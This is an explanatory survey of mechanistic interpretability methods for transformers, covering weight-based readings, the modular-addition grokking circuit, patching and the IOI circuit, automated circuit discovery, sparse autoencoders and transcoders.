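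They tested the keys on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most strongly, and graduate students looked for repeated patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. The patterns were mostly surface features in the lower layers, such as a shared last word, and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows.

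This is decent evidence that the neurons respond to something recognisable, but we can learn little from it about weaker activations. An average of 3.6 patterns per key suggests that many keys had more than one meaning. The researchers found the patterns by running the training data through the model, so they did not interpret the keys directly from the weights, as is done with a QK circuit.

Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value vector by the output matrix to rank the tokens in the vocabulary, then checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the example that most strongly activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from a random guess. The method also assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the output, an assumption the researchers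 called naive. A neuron in layer 3 may affect layer 5 in a way that multiplying by the output matrix doesn't reveal.

The layer's output also combined many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked next token was not the top-ranked token of any single value. So a list of what each neuron stores isn't enough to predict what the layer will do. The idea is still current. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the model's own keys and values with features that a separate network learns, and finds only a small advantage for the learned features.

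### Translating every matrix into words

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the vocabulary reading to all the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits. For any head in any layer, they computed the token tables W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E and W_U W_OV W_E. In a one-layer model, these tables are the full QK and OV circuits, but the models they studied had up to 24 layers, and the tables leave out the effects of the other layers.

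The justification is that a stream vector can be translated into vocabulary scores and back without loss, so every product inside the model has an equivalent in terms of tokens. In practice, the exact inverse translation worked badly because a person can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and those top entries represented the original vector poorly. The researchers instead used the transpose of the embedding matrix, which is only an approximation but kept more of the vector in the top entries.

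Some of the tables were easy to interpret. In GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, some heads linked tokens by gender, geography, part of speech or topic. These heads were chosen by hand, so they don't show how common such heads are. Among the MLP neurons, about 5% had keys and values whose top 100 tokens overlapped by at least 15%. The rest may still be meaningful, since a neuron may detect one thing and predict another, but the projection doesn't give a simple interpretation of them.

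Dar and colleagues also ran tests that went beyond picking examples. After training GPT-2 on film reviews, they projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary and often found words such as "amazing" and "masterpiece". They also used the vocabulary to pass activations from one model into the last layers of another, which they had trained to classify reviews. Without further training, the combined model reached about 70% accuracy with 3 of 11 random seeds and did no better than guessing (50%) with the other eight. The layers evidently use the vocabulary as a shared representation to some extent, but the failures make it hard to believe that it is the only one.

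### The main directions of one matrix

Another approach avoids choosing tokens or neurons in advance. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads along v, multiplies by σ and writes along u, like one of the single-direction heads in the earlier example. The read directions are all perpendicular to each other, as are the write directions, and the pieces are ordered by strength. Millidge and Black applied SVD to transformer weights in 2022. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits them with observing that the resulting directions are often interpretable, and *six and a half intuitions for svd* describes these directions as lining up with meaningful directions in the residual stream.

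SVD finds the directions that a matrix amplifies most, which need not be the features the network uses. Singular vectors must also be perpendicular to each other, but features in superposition can't all be perpendicular. And when two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions within their plane is equally valid, so an interpretation of either direction alone depends on which rotation the algorithm happens to return.

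Brown, a researcher who had studied singular directions in image models, reported that the strongest direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In one network it responded to fur or hair, which many classes share. Reading only the directions with the largest singular values also misses some of what the weights learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares trained transformer weights with random matrices and finds signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Researchers still use the technique because it needs no extra training. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies it to MLP weights as an alternative to training a separate model to explain them.

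### A network that adds on a circle

None of these readings explained a whole computation that involved MLP neurons. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came much closer by studying a small network with a very narrow task. The network takes two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and should output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons.

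The network turned out to treat the numbers as angles. A clock does something similar: 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the hand has gone past 12. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then works as follows:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
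3. The output weights use these to compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. This equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies and chooses the largest.

It needs several frequencies because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. Suppose a = 100 and b = 20, so the answer is 120 modulo 113, or 7. At frequency k = 14, the correct answer scores 1, but the answer 15 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the correct answer again scores 1, while 15 scores −0.990. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer and 0.008 for 15.

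Step 2 requires products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which a weighted sum of the inputs can't provide. An attention head can compute them because it multiplies an attention weight, which depends on both numbers, by a value, which depends on one. Two of the heads computed such products, each at a single frequency, while the other two mostly strengthened the signals from the embedding. The neurons then computed the remaining products.

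### The evidence for the algorithm

The first sign was in the embedding matrix, which was nearly zero at all but six frequencies. The later layers used five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix W_L = W_U W_out, where W_out holds the neurons' output weights, connects the neurons directly to the output. It has 113 rows and 512 columns, but Nanda and colleagues could approximate it with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

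They then measured the neurons' activations. Along the ten directions, the predicted cosines and sines of w(a + b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance, and the neuron's output weights used the same frequency.

Finally, the researchers changed the network to see whether these parts mattered:

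| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions from the neurons to the output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and random guessing gives a loss of about 4.7. Removing everything outside the proposed algorithm lowered the loss slightly, while removing the ten directions raised it above 4.7. An explanation that only described a correlation in the weights would be unlikely to pass both tests.

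The account is nearly complete, but the other 79 neurons don't fit the formulas well. More importantly for this subject, the researchers fitted the formulas to the neurons' activations instead of deriving them from the input weights. They used matrix products to analyze the steps before and after the nonlinearity, but relied on observation for the nonlinearity itself. They could run every input because the task has only 12,769. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treats how a network turns these features into exact addition as an open question, and studies a simpler network with no attention.

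Understanding the connections also explained how the network had learned. It memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on new ones until around the 10,000th, when its test accuracy rose sharply, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. They found that the addition circuit had been growing steadily long before the jump, though test accuracy alone did not show it. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

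Other networks trained in the same way used the same algorithm with three or four different frequencies. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later studies found that changing the architecture or training settings led to different circuits for the same task. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other operations, such as combining permutations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some modular operations have no known formula to look for, which makes an exact analysis much harder. Nanda and colleagues also needed a lot of manual work to analyze one circuit in one small network, and a language model has many circuits.

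### Where exact multiplication stops

Virtual weights and the QK and OV circuits are still the basic way to describe a connection through the residual stream. In an ordinary transformer, though, they describe only parts of a path, because three things interrupt the multiplication of weight matrices.

One obstacle to multiplying weights through a transformer is the nonlinear function in each MLP layer, which causes the same errors as in the expanded weights of InceptionV1. Some later networks use bilinear layers, which replace this function with a multiplication so that the weights can still be analyzed algebraically.

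Attention is another, because attention weights change with the text. If one token has a score of 2 and another has 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If a third token with a score of 2 is added, the first gets only 47%, although its score and the model's weights are the same.

The last problem is normalisation, which divides the residual stream by the size of its variation on each input. If another component doubles that size, every existing contribution reaches the next layer at half strength. Elhage and colleagues noted that paths through the same normalisation step can still be compared with each other, but not paths through different layers. The modular-addition network avoided this problem because its designers left normalisation out.

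Researchers can make multiplication through attention and normalisation exact by fixing the attention weights and scaling factors at their values for one input. The products are then correct for that input, but not necessarily for others.

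## Testing connections by intervention, 2022 to 2024

Multiplying weight matrices shows how one part of a transformer could affect another, but not whether the connection matters on a real piece of text, after attention, normalisation and the MLP layers have acted. From 2022, many researchers tested this by changing an activation inside the network, letting the rest of the network run, and measuring how the output changed.

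### Patching a node and patching a path

The basic experiment is activation patching. It uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, and a corrupted prompt, which is nearly the same but lacks the detail that determines the answer. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the clean prompt again while replacing one activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the output changes, the behaviour depends on something in that activation.

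This does not yet identify a connection, because the replaced activation affects everything after it. Suppose that node A feeds node B, and that both feed the output O:

B = ReLU(2A)

O = 3A − B

A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| What the researcher replaces | B | O | Change in O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A everywhere | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A only where O reads it | 2 | −2 | −3 |
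| A only where B reads it | 0 | 3 | +2 |

The direct effect of replacing A is −3 and the indirect effect, through B, is +2. Activation patching gives only the total, −1. If the weight from A to O were 2 instead of 3, the two effects would cancel and A would appear not to matter. The effects add up here because O is a plain sum of its inputs, unlike most nodes in a real network.

Replacing an activation along chosen routes only is called path patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to measure how one attention head affects another:

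1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head's output taken from the corrupted prompt and every other head's output fixed at its clean value. Record the input that the receiving head would get.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, giving the receiving head the recorded input, and let everything after it respond.

Holding the other heads' outputs fixed blocks any route through them. The MLP layers are still recomputed, so a "direct" connection between two heads can include MLP layers.

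Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four copies of the input are the same. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, the researcher replaces only x₃ with the corrupted input. The number of copies grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing every path separately is often impractical in a deep network.

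They used this method to check the account of induction heads that Elhage and colleagues had derived from weights. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the paths in that account explained 28% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 49%. The simple account described a real mechanism, but the induction heads also used information from other paths.

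### A circuit for finding the other name

The best-known result of path patching is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues tested it on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with the indirect object, "Mary", not the subject, "John". They called this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

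The model ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of their examples. Their main measure of success was the difference between the two logits, which averaged 3.56 in favor of the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the paper's own prompts, so the success rate probably depends on the prompts or the scoring.

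For corrupted prompts, the researchers kept the sentence but used three unrelated names. This removes any clue about which name to repeat while preserving the grammar. They started at the output and worked backwards, looking for the heads that affected it directly, then for the heads that affected those. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Number of heads | Main attention in the example | Role |
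|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | from "went" to the first "John" | mark "went" as following "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | from the second "John" to "went" | signal that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | from the second "John" to the first | send the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | from "to" to the second "John" | steer later heads away from "John" |
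| Name movers | 3 | from "to" to "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | from "to" to "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | varied | copy names if the name movers are missing |

The classes connect through all three kinds of composition that Elhage and colleagues had described. Previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads. Induction and duplicate-token heads mainly affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, which in turn affect the queries of the name movers. The altered queries make the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" instead of dividing their attention between the names.

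The S-inhibition heads send two kinds of information: which name to avoid, and the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names or a different word order. The results roughly fitted

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

where p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and n does the same for the name. (If the name is random, n is 0.) With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. So the circuit relies more on where "John" appeared than on the name itself. The induction heads also have an unexpected job here, since they supply a position instead of predicting the next word.

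This work relied less on weights. To check that the name mover heads copy names, the researchers multiplied the representation of a name by each head's OV matrix and then by the output matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They did not check the weights of the induction and duplicate-token heads in the same way because they lacked time.

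### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over, though they had expected the model to fail. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, caused the backup behavior, but they did not test this. Ablation can therefore be misleading, because a part that performs most of a task in the intact network may still seem unimportant when removed.

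They therefore tested the circuit in three ways. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value on the corrupted prompts.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. This definition is narrower than one that requires the circuit to match the model's computation, because it compares only outputs.

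A circuit is **complete** if it and the full model still agree after researchers remove the same heads K from both. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every choice of K. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because removing that mechanism from both stops the circuit from producing the answer but not the model. The IOI circuit's gap was small when researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the set with the largest gap, they found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference.

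**Minimality** means that every part is necessary. To test each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing that head as well would make a difference. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so by that test alone it would have been the better explanation. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete than the larger circuit, although the search for the worst set found similarly large gaps in both.

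Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model picks the name that appears only once, then mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the subject, which is the wrong name, in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the role of duplicate detection, although they admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

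The MLP layers remain a large gap in the explanation. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP layer after the first.

### Searching for edges automatically

The manual search took a lot of effort for one task in a small model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats heads and MLP layers as nodes, and draws an edge wherever one node's output is part of another's input. It starts with every edge and works from the output back to the input:

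1. Replace the information on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further the predictions move from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If the increase is below a threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the next edge.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023) tested its circuit-finding algorithm, ACDC, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should predict a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges (connections between components), or 0.2%. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

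ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended on the corrupted prompts, the measure and the threshold, and in one case on the order in which it visited edges. It also tended to miss the negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, because removing them doesn't make the model worse at the task.

Testing each edge also takes a long time. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects instead of measuring them. If an edge carries the vector e, and L is the chosen measure of performance, the estimated effect of corrupting that edge is

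(e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

Edge attribution patching needs only two forward runs of the model and one backward run to estimate the effect of every edge. The backward run computes the gradients for the clean run. The method then ranks the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top k. The user chooses k, so there is no standard share of edges to keep.

In tests on GPT-2 small and a four-layer model, edge attribution patching matched the manual circuits better overall than ACDC did. This was surprising because the method is only an approximation, and a poor one in the four-layer model, where its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Mistakes in the manual circuits may partly explain the result. Syed and colleagues recommended using the faster edge attribution patching first, then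 ACDC on what remained. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a later version that produces more faithful circuits by combining gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean activations.

Both methods have trouble with redundant connections. If an output is min(1, a + b), and a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, since the output doesn't change, and then keeps the other. Edge attribution patching gives both edges a score of zero, because a small change in either doesn't affect the output.

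Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searched for all the edges together. Their method, Edge Pruning, leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge an adjustable number z between 0 and 1. The receiving node gets

z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

Training adjusts these numbers to keep the predictions close to the full model's while pushing as many as possible to zero. At the end, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using 200 examples and keeping 3.4% of the edges:

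| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Lower divergence is better, and choosing between the two names at random would score 0.69, so the circuits from the two older methods did worse than random guessing at this size. The researchers who developed Edge Pruning ran this comparison themselves, but they tested the circuits on new examples, which earlier studies had not done.

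Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger, on true-or-false logic problems. One circuit, for prompts with written instructions, kept 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges (0.03%) and scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. Another, for prompts with worked examples, kept 1,464 edges. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model solves the problems in much the same way with both kinds of prompt. But a thousand edges were still too many to interpret fully, and they analysed only a small region.

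### What an edge leaves out

These methods map which heads and layers need to communicate for a task. The weights alone can't show this, because they describe every possible connection, not only the few that matter for that task.

But an edge is a coarse unit. In GPT-2 small it carries a vector of 768 numbers, and patching replaces the whole vector. Patching therefore doesn't show in which direction the first head writes the important information, or which of the second head's weights read it. Two edges can be equally important even if one carries information about a name and the other about a position. Later researchers used learned sparse features as narrower nodes, or split up the model's parameters to look for the weights behind the IOI circuit.

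An edge's importance is also specific to a task. GPT-2 small uses the same weights for every text, so an edge that the IOI circuit leaves out may be essential for another task. Even within the IOI task, patching can detect only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Both prompts contain the same cues that a name should come next, so the circuit can omit the edges that process those cues.

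### The score depends on the ablation

Researchers have to decide what to remove and what to put in its place, and these decisions affect the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then tested the IOI circuit again in several ways. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads with average activations, outside the token positions that the circuit specified, and got 87%. Miller and colleagues found that:

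- replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% in one version
- using activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages generally lowered it
- ignoring token positions and replacing activations everywhere also lowered it

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The result is awkward because the edge version with specified positions is the closest test of Wang and colleagues' claims.

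The score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. On the real task, the percentages for some individual prompts were in the tens of thousands. The circuit matches the model on average partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

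To test whether a better method could identify the right circuit, Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under that test, but not when its value is replaced with the one from another input of the same length, which changes nothing. When the researchers used the same kind of replacement to search for the circuit and to define the correct answer, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

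The choice of ablation therefore determines which question the experiment answers. Setting activations to zero helps show how GPT-2 small comes to produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences helps show how it favors one of two names. Circuits aren't arbitrary as a result, but a score of 87% in one study isn't comparable with 87% in another study with a different ablation.

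Another problem with using the IOI circuit as a reference answer is that an AI system that names the right heads may simply have read about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a reply in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads, citing published work that it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

### A network trained only for this task

A symbolic version of the task can be solved with far fewer than twenty-six heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small networks only on this version. Each sequence contains two names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, after which the network should give the other name. A one-layer network performed at chance with one head but was always right with two, even without MLP layers or normalisation.

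One head mostly writes the sum of the two names and the other mostly writes their difference. Adding the outputs cancels the wrong name:

(correct + wrong) + (correct − wrong) = 2 × correct

The match is approximate because the head that writes the difference also writes some of the sum. The circuit also depends on the architecture, even when the task is the same. A network with two layers of one head each learned the task almost as well but needed composition. Blocking the earlier head's effect on the later head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and blocking its effect on the values reduced it by about 93%.

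Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be overly complex because the models have to do many things at once. The experiment shows that the basic choice between two names needs very little machinery, but not that GPT-2 small could do without the rest of its circuit. The small network was trained on only six names, which always appear in the same places. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so nobody tested it on new ones. GPT-2 small handles names at varying positions in ordinary sentences, and many of its heads have other uses. The backup name movers are the best candidates for needless complexity, since the intact model barely uses some of them. But showing that they are unnecessary would require removing them and checking the model on all the other text it can handle.

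## Learned features as the ends of a connection, 2022 to 2024

An edge between two attention heads carries hundreds of numbers at once, so researchers looked for narrower units to connect. Single neurons are narrow enough, but they make poor endpoints because of superposition. Many neurons are polysemantic, and one feature is also spread over many neurons. The connection between two features is therefore spread over many weights, most of which also connect other features.

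One remedy would be to train networks that have no superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this by forcing activations to be sparse, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explained why with a toy case in which four equally common features each predict a different next token and the network has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron responds to one feature, the network predicts the right token on a quarter of inputs and gives three tokens equal probability on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always gives two tokens equal probability, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The group instead left its network unchanged and learned new units from the activations.

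### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rewrites an activation vector x as a few active features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e turns x into a list of feature activations f, which is usually much longer than x. The decoder matrix W_d turns the list back into x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a bias. Training minimises

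‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where the first term penalises errors and the second pushes most feature activations to zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to find, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards.

For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose that the encoder uses the same three directions and that all biases are zero:

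| Active features | x | Encoder output before the ReLU | f | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| First and second, each at strength 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the reconstruction is exact. With two, the encoder finds the right features but at half their strength, so the method works best when features are rarely active together. The first coordinate of x, by contrast, responds to all three features. The method needs the ReLU. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in one dimension. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while any purely linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance.

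Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they mainly studied one with 4,096. They avoided more powerful methods of finding sparse features because such methods might extract features from the activations that the network itself could not. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at the same method for the same problem, polysemantic neurons, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

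In a one-layer model, only the output weights lie between the MLP neurons and the predicted token. Apart from normalisation, a feature with direction dᵢ therefore changes the logits in proportion to

W_U W₂ dᵢ

where W₂ holds the neurons' output weights. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. The autoencoder's training doesn't use these numbers, so they are a useful check on an interpretation based on the texts that activate a feature. A feature that responds to Arabic script, for instance, raises the logits of tokens in Arabic script. Some features also formed chains through the text, in which one feature makes a token more likely and that token then activates another feature. Bricken and colleagues argued that several features were specific causal units with no matching neuron. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features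 are just a convenient description.

### Two dictionaries with an MLP layer between them

In a deeper model, a feature's effect passes through more layers before it reaches the output. Researchers can train one autoencoder on the activations before an MLP layer and another on those after it, but neither autoencoder shows how the layer turns the first set of features into the second. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an autoencoder feature usually combines very many neurons, so following it through an MLP layer would require accounting for each neuron's nonlinear function.

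An intervention shows how features are connected only on the input where it is run. Suppose patching on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. A feature for English surnames might activate the later feature too, and the Polish one might fail to activate it on other inputs. Gradients have the same limitation because they also change from one input to the next. Averaging over many inputs gives a single number for the connection, but hides which inputs the connection is active on.

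### Edges estimated from gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used gradients anyway and accepted that the edges would describe a particular dataset. They trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as dimensions. At each of these places, they wrote the activation vector as

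x = x̂ + ε

where ε is whatever the autoencoder misses, between 1% and 15% of the variance. Keeping ε leaves the model's output unchanged, so both the features and the errors can be nodes in a circuit.

Their main task was to match a verb to its subject. A clean prompt might be "The teacher" and the corrupted one "The teachers", with m, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", as the measure. The simplest way to estimate a node's effect is the formula from edge attribution patching, applied to nodes. It underestimated effects in the early layers, so Marks and colleagues combined gradients from ten points between the clean and corrupted activations. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d, they multiplied two gradients:

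effect ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u_corrupted − u_clean)

If m rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, d rises by 0.8 for each unit of u, and u falls from 3 to 0, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−3) = −1.2. When u and d are in the residual streams of neighbouring layers, some of this influence passes through attention and MLP features that have their own edges, so the method subtracts that part. It then drops every node and edge whose effect is below a chosen threshold.

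To measure faithfulness, Marks and colleagues compared the circuit C with the full model M and with an empty circuit ∅, fixing everything outside each circuit at its average:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on four types of sentence, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. Removing only a few nodes destroyed the model's performance, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

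This comparison probably makes the features look better than they are. Each error node is a whole vector, and the model did much worse when the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream. They also excluded the first two layers from the test, because features there respond to particular words that may not appear in new examples. They used "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of the vectors they studied. The choice of coordinates is arbitrary in the residual stream, so a circuit built from them is a weak baseline.

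The circuit that the researchers annotated in full was also much less faithful. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", it had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular and promote matching verbs. In a second pathway, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help move this information to the end of the clause, just before the main verb. More than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which suggests that the model handles the two structures similarly.

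Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They had trained it to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses, using examples in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They read through the 67 features in its circuit, judged that 55 were unrelated to profession, and removed them. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy at identifying gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The result is impressive because they chose the features without any balanced examples. But they removed features rather than connections, so the result is little evidence that the circuit's connections were right.

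### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connections that hold on every input. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input h and tries to produce the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

TC(h) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The result is a wider MLP layer with few active units. Each feature has an encoder vector, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the stream. If feature i is in an earlier layer and feature j in a later one, i adds zᵢ f_dec(i) to the stream, and j takes the dot product of the stream with f_enc(j). Leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of i to j is therefore

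zᵢ × (f_dec(i) · f_enc(j))

The dot product is a virtual weight between two learned features, and it stays the same for every input while the activation zᵢ changes. If zᵢ is 5 and the virtual weight is 0.6, feature i contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 to feature j. If j has a bias of −4, it turns on only when its contributions total more than 4, so the others must add more than 1.0. On an input where zᵢ is 1, the same connection contributes only 0.6.

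An influence can also pass through features in the layers between i and j. To find these routes on a given input, the algorithm looks for the largest contributions to j, then the largest contributions to those features, and so on. When a route passes through an attention head, the contribution from position s to position t is

A(t, s) × (f_enc(j) · W_O W_V h(s))

The method takes the attention weight A(t, s) from the run and doesn't explain it.

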